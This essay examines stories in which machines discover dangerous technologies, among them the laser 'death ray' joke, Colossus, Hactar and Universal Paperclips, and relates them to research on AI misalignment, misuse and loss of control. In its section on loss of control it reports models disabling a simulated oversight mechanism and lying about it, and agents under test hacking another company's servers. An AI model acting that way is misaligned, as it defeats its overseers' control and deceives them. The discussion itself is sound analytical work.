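# Stories of machines that discover dangerous technologies, and their effect on public fears about AI

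## The machine that discovers something deadly

In a common joke about artificial intelligence (AI), a computer discovers lasers, and everyone is doomed. The same basic plot turns up in novels, films, news reports and the scenarios that AI researchers write. A machine works out something new and dangerous by itself, and disaster follows, or people expect it to. Here, *machine-discovery story* means any story, joke or report with this plot. The laser is an odd choice of doomsday device, since people already have lasers, but a poison or a super-weapon can play the same role.

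The plot has four steps:

1. People give a machine a task.
2. The machine finds something that its makers did not know.
3. The find gives the machine power.
4. People try to stop it and cannot, or never get the chance to try.

The film *Transcendence* (2014) includes most of these steps. Scientists upload a colleague's mind to a computer, where it becomes more powerful, funds its own research by trading stocks, and seeks breakthroughs in nanotechnology and biology. It copies itself across the internet, so nobody can simply switch it off, though a computer virus eventually defeats it. The second step, discovery, separates this plot from other stories of machines that take over. In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), the world's telephone network wakes up and interferes with military systems, and the satellites that link it don't respond to the order to shut down.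 That machine is powerful and nobody can stop it, but it discovers nothing and uses only what people had already built.

### What the joke leaves out

The joke skips from the second step to the end, leaving out why the machine would do harm, how an idea becomes a physical device, and why nobody intervenes.

The laser joke would fit misalignment, misuse or a plain mistake. A discovery about light gives a computer no reason to hurt anybody, so any harmful aim has to come from somewhere else. Researchers call it *misalignment* when an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, and *misuse* when people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes the two by who has the bad intent, because the defences differ. Against misuse, a developer limits who can reach the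 dangerous abilities and watches for bad requests. Against misalignment, the developer tries to train the system better and, in case that fails, treats it as an untrusted insider. The paper puts mistakes in a separate category, such as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

Aligning an AI can make misuse worse, because an AI that faithfully does what people ask will also do what a poisoner asks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think some approaches could in principle avoid the tradeoff.

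*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes two ways a machine could acquire a goal that nobody intended. In the first, people specify a goal that poorly matches the one they have in mind. For example, researchers who trained AI systems on human feedback about their answers got systems that were better at convincing the human judges but no better at being right. In the second, the specified goal is fine, but the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. One group trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent could still play skilfully, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

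Neither fault amounts to a wish to hurt anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a machine might seek power without such a wish, because having more resources and nobody able to interfere would help it towards almost any goal. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied to such worries in 2018 that natural selection gave people their drive for dominance and that a superintelligent machine need not share it. Pinker's point seems to count more against the film villain than against Bostrom's machine, which seeks power without any drive for dominance.

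The second gap in the joke is between knowing how to make something deadly and making it. The best evidence on this gap comes from biology, where AI systems already design new molecules and proteins. Bengio and colleagues report that these designs often fail, and someone has to test them in a laboratory to find the ones that work. Some experts they cite think most novices who wanted a biological weapon would still be unable to get the equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out the complicated procedures, even with an AI's advice. A machine acting alone would presumably face the same obstacles and would need people or robots to do the physical work. The gap is narrowing somewhat, though, because AI agents can now operate some laboratory equipment.

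That leaves the question of why nobody turns the machine off. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing thought that even then, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. Elsewhere that year he was less sure that turning off the power would work, and wrote that at some stage we should expect machines to take control as they do in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

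Several things have to go wrong at once for the switch to fail. Bengio and colleagues use the term *loss of control* for the case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They give three conditions, all of which a person who tells the laser joke takes for granted. The system must be capable of undermining human control, which would require the ability to hide what it is doing, carry out long plans and block countermeasures. It must tend to use those abilities to undermine control. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. For example, a system with access to cloud computing can start up new machines, whereas a customer-service chatbot cannot.

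One laboratory study provides some evidence on the first condition. Models that researchers had told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless judged in February 2026 that existing systems fell well short of the abilities that loss of control would require. That summer, AI agents under test at OpenAI unexpectedly got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers, in an intrusion that lasted days. This was far from an irreversible loss of control, but it makes the February assessment less reassuring.

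### From faster science to dangerous science

The idea of a machine that makes scientific discoveries has a long history in serious writing, and the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about it repeatedly. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that people would then hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) predicted "an explosive development in science", with big advances in medicine from one month to the next and perhaps only a minor part left for human researchers.

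The best-known version came later, in an essay by Good (1966) on the "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Today the usual term is *superintelligence*, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

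Companies that build AI still use a version of Good's argument in their planning. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems which automate research will make possible more and better AI systems, which will automate more research in a runaway loop. People would then have very little time to notice a problem and react to it. This at least partly explains why nobody intervenes, even if the machine isn't cunning. But Shah and colleagues also rely on progress being roughly continuous, without a single leap from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human work obsolete. The joke depends on such a leap, because doom follows directly from a single discovery.

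Why should faster science mean faster dangerous science? The short answer is *dual use*, a term for research or tools that serve both helpful and harmful ends. The knowledge that goes into a medicine overlaps with the knowledge that goes into a toxin, and a tool that speeds up work on one will often speed up work on the other. Biology again supplies the figures, which Bengio and colleagues collect:

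- OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, a skill that helps vaccine researchers and weapon-makers alike.
- Researchers used an AI model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria, not people.
- One study judged that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools.

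It is much harder to say what these numbers mean for actual danger. The direct way to find out is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI's help and with only the internet. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but they had small samples and perhaps unrepresentative participants, and better models soon made them out of date. A more recent study found that AI systems without safeguards helped people substantially with harmless tasks that stand in for steps towards a biological weapon. This research is about an AI helping a person who wants a weapon, so the evidence bears on misuse. It gives little direct support to the story in which the machine makes the discovery and then acts on it alone.

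### How much doom

The joke ends with a claim about scale. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. Most discoveries one can imagine a machine making would be far less serious than this. A new poison that killed thousands of people would be terrible, but it would leave humanity's long-term prospects much as they were.

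Experts disagree sharply about whether AI poses an existential risk. Bengio and colleagues report that some find extinction through loss of control plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The dispute is about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them, and present evidence doesn't settle any of these questions.

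Disaster also doesn't require the third step of the plot, in which a machine gains power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through the disruption AI causes, even if no AI takes control. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish a passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer direct what happens. Both possibilities are poor material for jokes and films.

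### Malice in film, indifference in theory

Scholars who compare fictional takeovers with theoretical ones usually begin with motive. In popular films, the machines hate or fear people and set out to destroy them, and the standard example is Skynet, the defence computer of the *Terminator* series. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a self-funded think-tank report on whether machine intelligence might suddenly surpass our own, Eden (2016) maintains that nearly all careful writers on the subject reject this picture. The risk they describe comes from indifference, like that of people who build a motorway over an anthill without any ill will towards the ants. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the same comparison in 2015, using a hydroelectric scheme that floods an anthill.

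Eden also cites Bostrom's paperclip scenario, in which well-meaning programmers build a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips. It converts the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories because its goal includes no stopping point and no requirement to spare anyone. Eden suggests that if fantasy can help at all, the better tale is *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a careless beginner sets powerful forces going and cannot control them.

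The other difference is how events unfold. Films usually show a long war between robot soldiers and a human resistance, which the humans usually win. Bostrom and other theorists expect that an attempted takeover by a far more capable machine would succeed or fail quickly. Such a machine would have little use for an army of humanoid robots, because a germ weapon, or perhaps nanotechnology, would work faster. Bostrom calls the preference for scenarios that make a good plot "good story bias". The laser joke is closer to the theory than to the films, because the machine's discovery leads straight to the ending without a war.

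The contrast is useful but rough. The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) act without malice. They obey an order to guard people from harm so thoroughly that people are allowed to do almost nothing. Eden exempts *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* from his complaint about films. Not all the theorists expect speed, either; the accounts Eden surveys range from a few hours to several decades. The word "indifference" can also sound too mild. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI as an adversary because a system that works against its developers' wishes calls for the same precautions whether or not it bears them ill will.

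People who write about AI also disagree about how stories of machines discovering dangerous technologies affect audiences. Some think the stories make people fear the wrong dangers. Others think they are useful warnings that get people to take a real danger seriously before it arrives. Still others think the stories hardly matter and that people's fears about AI come mostly from elsewhere.

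## Why the joke is about lasers

A laser makes an intense beam of light whose waves have the same colour and travel in step. The physicist Theodore Maiman built the first one in 1960, and newspapers soon wrote about death rays and a "horror weapon". The joke about a computer that discovers lasers depends on an old association between lasers and doomsday weapons, which this coverage helped to establish. Nobody seems to have recorded who first told the joke, so it makes sense to treat it as a type that many people could have made up separately.

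### The announcement of 7 July 1960

Maiman worked at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, the research arm of an aircraft company. His laser was a small rod of synthetic ruby inside a coiled photographer's flash lamp. A burst of light from the lamp gave energy to atoms in the ruby, which released it as red light. The rod's silvered ends reflected this light back and forth, which made more and more atoms release light, and some of it escaped at one end.

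The device first worked on 16 May. *And then there was light* (Rigby, 2010) describes how the journal *Physical Review Letters* rejected Maiman's paper and Hughes became nervous that Bell Labs, a much better-funded rival, was close behind. Maiman wanted to publish first, but Hughes called in the press before any journal had printed the result.

According to Brown's *LASERs at 50*, reporters from the world's major papers packed a room at New York's Delmonico Hotel. Maiman told them that concentrated light had "industrial, chemical and medical purposes", as quoted in HRL Laboratories' *Dr. Theodore Maiman (1927-2007)*. *The Laser* (1960), a report on the demonstration in the trade magazine Electronics World, describes a device smaller than a water tumbler. It adds space communications and basic physics to the list of uses and does not mention weapons. The photographer thought the original laser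 was too small to impress anyone and had Maiman pose with a larger, later model, so the newspapers printed a picture of the wrong laser.

The reporters wanted to know about weapons. Maiman gave his own account twenty years later in The Christian Science Monitor's *THE LASER; WHIZ-BANG HEIR TO THE LIGHTBULB*. One reporter kept asking whether the laser could be a weapon, and Maiman kept putting him off. Finally the reporter asked whether he would rule out anyone ever using it as one. Maiman said he wouldn't, and the reporter thanked him and rushed out. The science writer Jeff Hecht tells much the same story in *Half a Century of Laser Weapons*. But an obituary, The New York Sun's *Theodore Maiman, 81, Invented First Working Laser*, says Maiman told reporters there was "no present indication" that the laser could work as a death ray.

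He may well have said both things, since a scientist can see no sign of a weapon today and still be unable to rule one out forever. Nearly every honest scientist would have had to give the reporter the same answer about nearly any new source of energy, so the answer contained almost no information about lasers.

The Associated Press went further that October. *The first news report of the laser (1960)* (2020), a Skulls in the Stars blog post that overlooks the July coverage, quotes a syndicated article with the subheading "Satellite with ray could control Earth". When the agency's reporter asked about a death ray, Maiman said that he didn't know and hadn't done enough research, and that anything he knew about other laboratories' work on destructive radiation would be secret. His answer probably did little to calm anyone. The article also reported his hopes that the laser could be used in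 brain surgery and to remove cancers.

### The headline and its variants

People who write about the laser often quote a "death ray" headline from that week, but they disagree about the wording and mostly don't name the newspaper. *Remembering the Maverick Pioneer Behind the Laser*, a website about Maiman, provides some firmer evidence by listing three headlines with their newspapers and dates. *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* (Nelson, Collins and Kaiser, 2010) adds the *New York Times* front-page headline.

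| Headline | Newspaper and date | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| "L.A. Man Discovers Science Fiction Death Ray" | *Los Angeles Herald*, no date | Hecht; Rigby has the same words without naming the paper |
| "L.A. Man Invents Death Ray!" | Unnamed papers "across the nation" | The Christian Science Monitor |
| "LA Man Builds Death Ray" | Unnamed papers, the next morning | Brown |
| "Light Brighter Than Sun" | *Los Angeles Herald Express*, 7 July | *Remembering the Maverick Pioneer Behind the Laser* |
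| "Hughes Research Victory: Horror Weapon Looms" | *Evening Outlook*, Santa Monica, 7 July | *Remembering the Maverick Pioneer Behind the Laser* |
| "Atomic Powered Sun-Brilliant Lamp Readied" | *Los Angeles Mirror News*, 7 July | *Remembering the Maverick Pioneer Behind the Laser* |
| "Light Amplification Claimed by Scientist" | *New York Times*, 8 July | Nelson and colleagues |

Hecht gives the most specific version, in which Maiman got back to California and found the headline in two-inch red type. The *Herald* was presumably the *Herald Express*, but the website lists a quite different headline for that paper on 7 July. Both could be right, because Maiman may have seen a later edition or the next day's paper. The wording may also have become more colourful as people retold the story. Most likely, a Los Angeles newspaper, probably the *Herald Express*, ran a death-ray headline within a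 day or two of the announcement, but its exact words will remain uncertain until someone finds the page.

The coverage was more mixed than the legend suggests. The *Times* ran a sober headline and hedged with the word "claimed". Rigby mentions the melodramatic headline as a single case, which doesn't fit well with the *Monitor*'s account of death-ray coverage across the nation. But the Santa Monica headline about a horror weapon is attributed to a specific newspaper and date, so the famous headline isn't the only evidence that the press presented the laser as a weapon.

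Bell Labs saw what had happened to Maiman and prepared replies for its own scientists that would deflect death-ray questions without giving reporters anything to quote. This worked at first, but in March 1961 Nelson, a member of the team, used the rehearsed wording at a press conference in Detroit, and the next day's *Detroit News* printed a list of applications with the death ray at the top. His colleague Arthur Schawlow would joke to audiences that he was considering countermeasures against the laser death ray, then show a slide of a medieval knight in shining armour.

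Reporters were so ready to hear "death ray" partly because they had known the idea since childhood. H. G. Wells gave his Martians a heat ray in 1898, and children in the 1950s could play with toys like the 1954 cap gun described in MoPOP's museum record *Hubley Atomic Disintegrator Ray Gun*. Once the laser existed, science fiction writers turned their ray guns into lasers "with a stroke of the pen", as GlobalSpec's *For Credible Lasers, See Inside* puts it.

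But fiction was only part of the reason. In May 1958 the director of the Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA, told Congress that its work might lead to a death ray that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The next year, the physicist Gordon Gould and his backer asked ARPA for $300,000 to build a laser and got a contract for $999,000. Gould later told Hecht that the colonels were "just too eager to believe". By the time a reporter asked Maiman about weapons in 1960, the American government was already paying for work on them.

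### What lasers turned out to be for

Maiman's list of peaceful uses proved largely accurate. About 18 months after the press conference, surgeons in New York used a laser to destroy a tumour of the retina. Lasers now read barcodes, cut and weld metal, correct eyesight and carry most of the world's long-distance data through glass fibres. Physics World cites a market survey that counted 733 million sales of diode lasers in 2004.

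The armed forces also found uses for the laser, mostly different from those in the headlines. HRL Laboratories' *THE FIRST LASER* notes that the military was especially interested in weapons, but that the biggest early application was in tracking, sensing and measuring distance. A soldier can also point a laser at a tank so that a shell or bomb homes in on the reflected light. American aircraft used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. Maiman liked to recall a party at which the actress Bette Davis asked him how it felt to be responsible for all that death and destruction. He eventually replied that he knew of nobody killed by a laser, but of several people healed by one. Davis had more of a point than he allowed if deaths from laser-guided bombs are counted.

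The beam that destroys things by itself took much longer. Hecht's history of the attempts shows what stood in the way:

- **Heat.** Early glass and ruby rods shattered when engineers pushed them to higher power, and ARPA scaled down that line of work around 1965.
- **Size.** Engineers thought that damaging a military target would take about a megawatt of sustained power. Gas lasers got closer to it, but one design was so large and complex that critics called it a ten-ton watch.
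- **Aim.** In one Air Force test against a flying drone, the beam locked onto a weather tower instead and melted it.
- **Air.** Focusing a powerful beam through the atmosphere onto a moving target proved so hard that the services lost enthusiasm in the early 1980s.

Spending heavily didn't remove these obstacles quickly. President Reagan's missile-defence programme spent about $1 billion a year on optics, including lasers, in the mid-1980s. The *Monitor* had reported in 1980 that lasers able to destroy missiles, ships and satellites could be in service by 1990. In 2010 a laser in a converted Boeing 747 destroyed two test missiles, but it fell far short of what the military needed, and the Pentagon cancelled it. Smaller, electrically powered lasers have done better. In 2025 Israel announced that its forces had used them to shoot down drones in combat.

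The reporters of 1960 were right that a laser weapon was possible, but wrong about its scale and when it would arrive. A laser weapon useful against small aircraft came some 65 years after the first laser, and no laser satellite threatens the earth. Like the joke, the Associated Press story went straight from a discovery to world domination, leaving out decades of engineering.

### Why a laser is funny and a virus is not

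The joke begins with a computer of enormous intelligence discovering something, so a listener expects something new. The discovery is the laser, which is older than most of the people who tell the joke and which many of them use to entertain a cat. The teller then says that everyone is doomed, as though this followed from the discovery.

The joke works because a laser is harmless enough in daily life to be a ridiculous cause of doom, yet still looks like a doomsday weapon. It owes that image to ray guns, *Goldfinger* (1964), in which a laser almost cuts James Bond in half, and many other films. A virus would remove most of the humour, because "A computer discovers a deadly virus, and everyone is doomed" could be a headline, and after the Covid-19 pandemic few listeners would need help to imagine the rest. A toaster would be merely silly, because people don't fear toasters. In a trade-magazine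 item about laser weapons, Keller (2019) observes that adding lasers to any plan makes it seem "infinitely more exciting".

A psychological theory of humour fits this pattern fairly well. In *Benign Violations* (2010), Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren propose that people laugh when something seems wrong or threatening but also seems all right at the same time. On this account, a virus isn't funny because it doesn't seem all right, and neither is a toaster, because it doesn't seem wrong or threatening. In later experiments, McGraw and colleagues found that distance, such as distance in time, tends to make terrible events funnier, whereas small mishaps are funnier when they are close. The death-ray scare is now distant enough to laugh at. Still, the theory is flexible enough to explain most jokes after the fact, and nobody seems to have tested it on this one.

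The comedy *Austin Powers: International Man of Mystery* (1997) has a similar laser joke. Its villain, Dr. Evil, wakes after being frozen for thirty years and tells his staff, stressing the word "laser", that he will use a heat beam to burn a hole in the ozone layer. His deputy has to tell him that the ozone layer already has one. By the time Dr. Evil wakes, his technology has become ordinary and the catastrophe he threatens has partly happened without him.

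The target of the laser joke is unclear. Someone who thinks fears about AI are overblown can tell it to mock people who jump from "the machine found something" to "we will all die". Someone who shares those fears can tell it as an affectionate parody of how their own worry sounds at a party. The joke can also make fun of the computer for using all its intelligence to reinvent something from 1960.

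As an argument, the sceptical version relies on the fact that people already have lasers and are fine. But lasers are the kind of dangerous technology that has been easiest to live with, so they are a poor guide to other discoveries. A laser weapon needs a large power supply and a clear line of sight, and it harms only what it hits. Its builders had to solve hard problems in public view over decades, which gave everyone else time to adapt. Someone would also have to overcome laboratory difficulties to produce a pathogen that spreads from person to person, but it would then make its own copies, so nobody would have to scale it up.

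### Hactar, who was asked for the ultimate weapon

Douglas Adams wrote a fuller comic version in *Life, the Universe and Everything* (1982), the third *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* novel. The warlike Silastic Armorfiends of Striterax order a computer named Hactar to design the Ultimate Weapon. When Hactar asks what they mean by "ultimate", they tell it to look the word up in a dictionary, and they go back to fighting.

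Hactar takes them literally. It designs a very small bomb that would destroy the universe by connecting the core of every major sun to the core of every other. The Armorfiends try to use the bomb to blow up an enemy munitions dump, and are annoyed when it fails to go off. Hactar explains that it built in a small flaw because it could think of no consequence of leaving the bomb alone that would be worse than the known consequence of setting it off. The Armorfiends smash the computer to dust, and later find another way to wipe themselves out.

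This supplies two of the steps that the laser joke leaves out, the harmful aim and the physical means to carry it out. The aim comes from the customers, who want a weapon and have an army to use it. They make it far more harmful by stating it carelessly. They wanted a bomb big enough for a munitions dump but asked for one that would end everything. They can presumably also build whatever their computer designs, since their civilisation is permanently at war.

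Adams then reverses the question of why nobody intervenes, because in his story the machine does. Hactar's misalignment saves the universe, since a perfectly obedient Hactar would have delivered a working bomb. The story illustrates unusually well Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's worry that an AI which faithfully follows instructions will also follow terrible ones, though Adams wrote it more than forty years before their paper.

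Hactar survives as a cloud of dust in space because its makers had built it so that every particle carried the pattern of the whole. Over a very long time, it comes to regret failing in its original purpose. The cloud surrounds the planet Krikkit and hides the stars, so the people there grow up believing that they are alone. Hactar lets them find a wrecked spaceship, and once they have seen the rest of the universe, they decide to destroy it. Hactar later tries to get its bomb to them.

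Hactar has a goal of its own, left over from an old instruction. It barely has a body, so it gets people to do the physical work by shaping what they know and want. The Armorfiends had tried to shut it down by destroying its hardware, but it survived. This part of the novel fills all three gaps in the laser joke, which may be why it is more unsettling than the part about the dictionary.

### "Universal Paperclips" and the thought experiment behind it

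The game designer Frank Lantz released "Universal Paperclips", a free browser game, in 2017. The player is an AI that makes paperclips, and the game opens with little more than some numbers and a button that makes one clip. The player sells the clips, adjusts the price, and buys wire and machines that do the clicking. As production grows, the humans in charge award points of "trust", which the player spends on processors and memory. With these, the player can buy "projects", which are the AI's discoveries.

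The early projects are dull improvements to machines and marketing. Later ones include a cure for cancer, world peace and a solution to global warming, all of which the player completes to gain trust. A cure for male baldness brings more trust than the cure for cancer. Eventually the player has enough trust to release a fleet of "HypnoDrones", after which humans disappear from the game without explanation. In the next phases, the player converts the earth into wire, factories and clips, then sends out self-copying probes to do the same to the rest of the universe. The game ends when about 3 × 10^55 paperclips exist and no other matter is left.

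Lantz supplies the missing motive by giving it to the player. The screen shows a number that can go up, and within an hour or so many players badly want it to. They don't hate humanity, but by the time the HypnoDrones become available, they see them as the next upgrade. Players find that they have stopped thinking about people, so they don't have to take a machine's indifference on trust, as readers of an essay would.

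The game also shows convincingly why nobody stops the machine. People give the AI a factory at the start, and it gains computing power because it keeps being useful. Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control include an opportunity created by how people deploy a system, and in the game humans provide that opportunity gradually, by awarding the AI points of trust. Their decisions look sensible at the time, because it would seem strange to switch off an AI that had just cured cancer.

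The HypnoDrones are the weak point in the game's story. They transfer control of the world at a single click, with no explanation of how they work. Everything before that is worked out in detail, down to the price of wire, but this crucial step is as magical as the laser. A sceptic could fairly say that the whole dispute is about whether anything could do what the HypnoDrones do.

Lantz took the idea from the paperclip scenario in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom picked paperclips because they are trivial. He argued that high intelligence doesn't by itself give a machine sensible goals, so almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any aim, an idea he later named the orthogonality thesis. *Superintelligence* (2014) considers the obvious fix of asking for a limited number of clips. Suppose the machine's goal is to make at least one million.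 After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it has no other goal, it may as well keep making clips or build better equipment to check the count, since even a tiny gain in certainty outweighs anything it would use up.

The most common objection is that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would surely understand that its owners didn't want this. Pinker has made this point with some scorn. Bostrom's side replies that understanding what people want is different from wanting it oneself. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim perfectly without wanting what the victim wants. The objection has some force against versions of the story in which the machine merely misreads an order. Today's chatbots are quite good at working out what a person means by a sloppy request, and few would respond to an order for paperclips the way Hactar would.

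But in another version, the trouble arises earlier, during training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who was discussing paperclip maximisers at about the same time as Bostrom, has complained that people misunderstand the example as a story about a factory owner who gets what he asked for. He had in mind a machine whose training leaves it with a goal nobody chose, such as filling space with tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. Better understanding of instructions would not prevent that. It is much harder to say whether training is likely to produce such single-minded goals, and neither the thought experiment nor the game provides evidence about it.

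### Can a joke change anyone's mind?

The most relevant study of humour and persuasion is *All Joking Aside* by Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne (2007), who gave students comedians' material on social issues and looked at how they processed it. Students who found the material funny liked the comedian more, paid closer attention and argued back less, all of which should make a message more persuasive. But they also discounted the material as just a joke, with no bearing on what they really thought.

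The researchers also found some evidence of a *sleeper effect*, in which a message has more influence later than at first. The usual explanation is that people remember the content but forget why they dismissed it. If this applied to the laser joke, a listener might laugh today and, some weeks later, have a slightly stronger sense that computers discover deadly things.

The sleeper effect may not apply strongly to the laser joke. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) reviewed many experiments and found that the effect was more likely when the reason to doubt a message came after it and when the message had made a strong initial impression. People usually know from the first words that they are hearing a joke, and the laser joke contains no argument that could make much of an impression.

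*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk Into a Bar*, a meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and colleagues (2018), combined several decades of studies and found that humour had a weak positive effect on persuasion on average. But joking about a danger can also make it seem less serious. When Moyer-Gusé and colleagues (2011) showed students a television comedy with a storyline about unintended pregnancy, the jokes about pregnancy made the students less inclined to argue with the message, but also made the consequences of unprotected sex seem less serious. In an experiment with videos about climate change, Christofer Skurka and colleagues (2018) found that humour could encourage young adults to take part in activism, but fear raised their sense of risk more dependably. On this evidence, a joke about AI doom could spread the idea of a deadly discovery while making it seem less worrying.

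The effect might also depend on what listeners already believed. Heather LaMarre and colleagues (2009) asked Americans about Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a blustering conservative on television. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said. The laser joke's target is at least as unclear as Colbert's was, so worried and unworried listeners may each take the joke as support for their own view.

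No published study appears to have tested whether jokes about AI doom make people more or less afraid of AI. An experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could give one group the joke, another a serious version of the same plot, and a third something unrelated, then ask everyone about AI immediately and again a few weeks later. Until someone does this, estimates of the joke's effect have to rest on studies of pregnancy, climate change and political comedy, where most people already had a fair idea of the danger or dispute. Many people who hear about a computer that discovers lasers have no such idea about AI, and it is hard to say whether that would make the joke matter more or less.

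## Colossus and Skynet: film computers that invent weapons

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, two computers work out new physics and soon afterwards rule the world. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a computer called Skynet builds killer robots and a time machine. But Colossus and Skynet take power with nuclear weapons that people had already given them, and their discoveries contribute little to either disaster.

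### From multiplication tables to gravitation

The American government builds Colossus to control its nuclear missiles. The computer sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a radioactive moat, which keep enemies from attacking it but also keep its designer, Charles Forbin, from switching it off. Its first message is that there is another system. Colossus has worked out that the Soviets have a similar computer, called Guardian. The CIA had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project but didn't know what it was.

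Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and both governments agree. Polster and Ross transcribe the scenes that follow on the *Colossus* page of their website about mathematics in films. Colossus starts with the multiplication table, and the head of the CIA rings Forbin to ask whether this is "a colossal sense of humour". It reaches calculus in less than an hour, and soon Forbin can't follow the printout. A colleague says that it must be beyond any human being, but Forbin disagrees, because they can study it in detail later and it might become "new knowledge for mankind". He later tells the President that a few hours' study has produced a new statement about gravitation and support for the astronomer Arthur Eddington's theory of the expanding universe.

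The two computers switch to a language that no human can read. The American and Soviet leaders fear that military secrets are leaking, so they cut the link. When the leaders refuse to reconnect the machines, each computer fires a missile at the other's country, and the leaders then restore the link. Colossus stops the missile headed for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town.

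From then on Colossus rules by threat. Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer on orders from the computers, which consider him redundant. When programmers try to overload Colossus, it has them executed. When the two governments secretly start to disarm their missiles, it lets them think they are succeeding, then detonates two, killing thousands of people.

### How much the physics matters

The film never returns to gravitation. Colossus designs a voice for itself and a larger computer for the island of Crete, but it doesn't invent a weapon. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, an analysis by a writer on interface design, points out that the characters talk about the computer's intelligence far more than the audience sees it. Early on, they are impressed that Colossus switched to a backup when a satellite lost power, which is ordinary automation. The film uses the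 new physics mainly to persuade the audience that the computer is smarter than its makers.

The computers' advanced knowledge also affects the plot once. Their exchange becomes too fast for anyone to follow, so the leaders cut the link, and the computers launch the first missiles. But the leaders are afraid of a leak, and they could have panicked about that even if the computers had been exchanging nothing more advanced than troop movements.

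Taking away the missiles would change much more, because Colossus could still discover new physics but could not punish anyone for ignoring its orders. In the film, Forbin concludes that the missiles are the computer's only real power. Even that power is incomplete, since Sci-fi Interfaces notes that Colossus can launch the missiles but cannot aim them. To threaten the rest of the world, it has to order the two governments to retarget their missiles, which gives them a chance to disarm the missiles faster.

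Colossus's most important discovery is its first, that Guardian exists, which gives it an ally with a second arsenal. But this is intelligence about the Soviet Union rather than a new technology, and human spies were already partway to finding it.

Unlike the laser joke, the film gives its machine a reason to do harm. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the computer as developing ambitions of its own. Sci-fi Interfaces treats it as doing what its makers asked, which was to prevent war. Its writer estimates that wars have killed between 150 million and a billion people, so a machine that only counted deaths could accept killing a million people if that ended war for good. This reading fits the ending better, because Colossus tells the world that it has prevented war as designed. Its makers gave it a goal that poorly matched the one they intended, one of the two routes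 to misalignment that Bengio and colleagues describe.

Humanity survives, but it permanently loses any say over its future, so the ending would count as an existential catastrophe. In a line that *Evil AI @ The Movies* quotes, Colossus predicts that people will come to defend it out of "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest". Forbin answers "Never!", though in the novel he ends on a less certain "Never?"

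Everything the computer does in *Colossus* depends on the human decision to hand it control of the missiles, and this is the weak point of the plot. An academic essay on the film objects that the audience has to accept that both superpowers irrevocably gave a computer control of their missiles. Sci-fi Interfaces finds most of the plot believable but also objects to engineers leaving themselves no way to shut the computer down. The decision has a rough military logic, since an enemy might also be able to switch off a deterrent that its owners can switch off.

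### Skynet gets the missiles first

*The Terminator* uses the name Skynet only twice, according to the BBC's *How 1984’s The Terminator predicted our AI fears*. The film is mostly about a killer robot chasing a woman called Sarah Connor through Los Angeles. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains in a few lines that America trusted a new network of defence computers "to run it all", and that the network decided to exterminate everyone. The name Skynet may refer to President Reagan's plan for missile defence with lasers in space.

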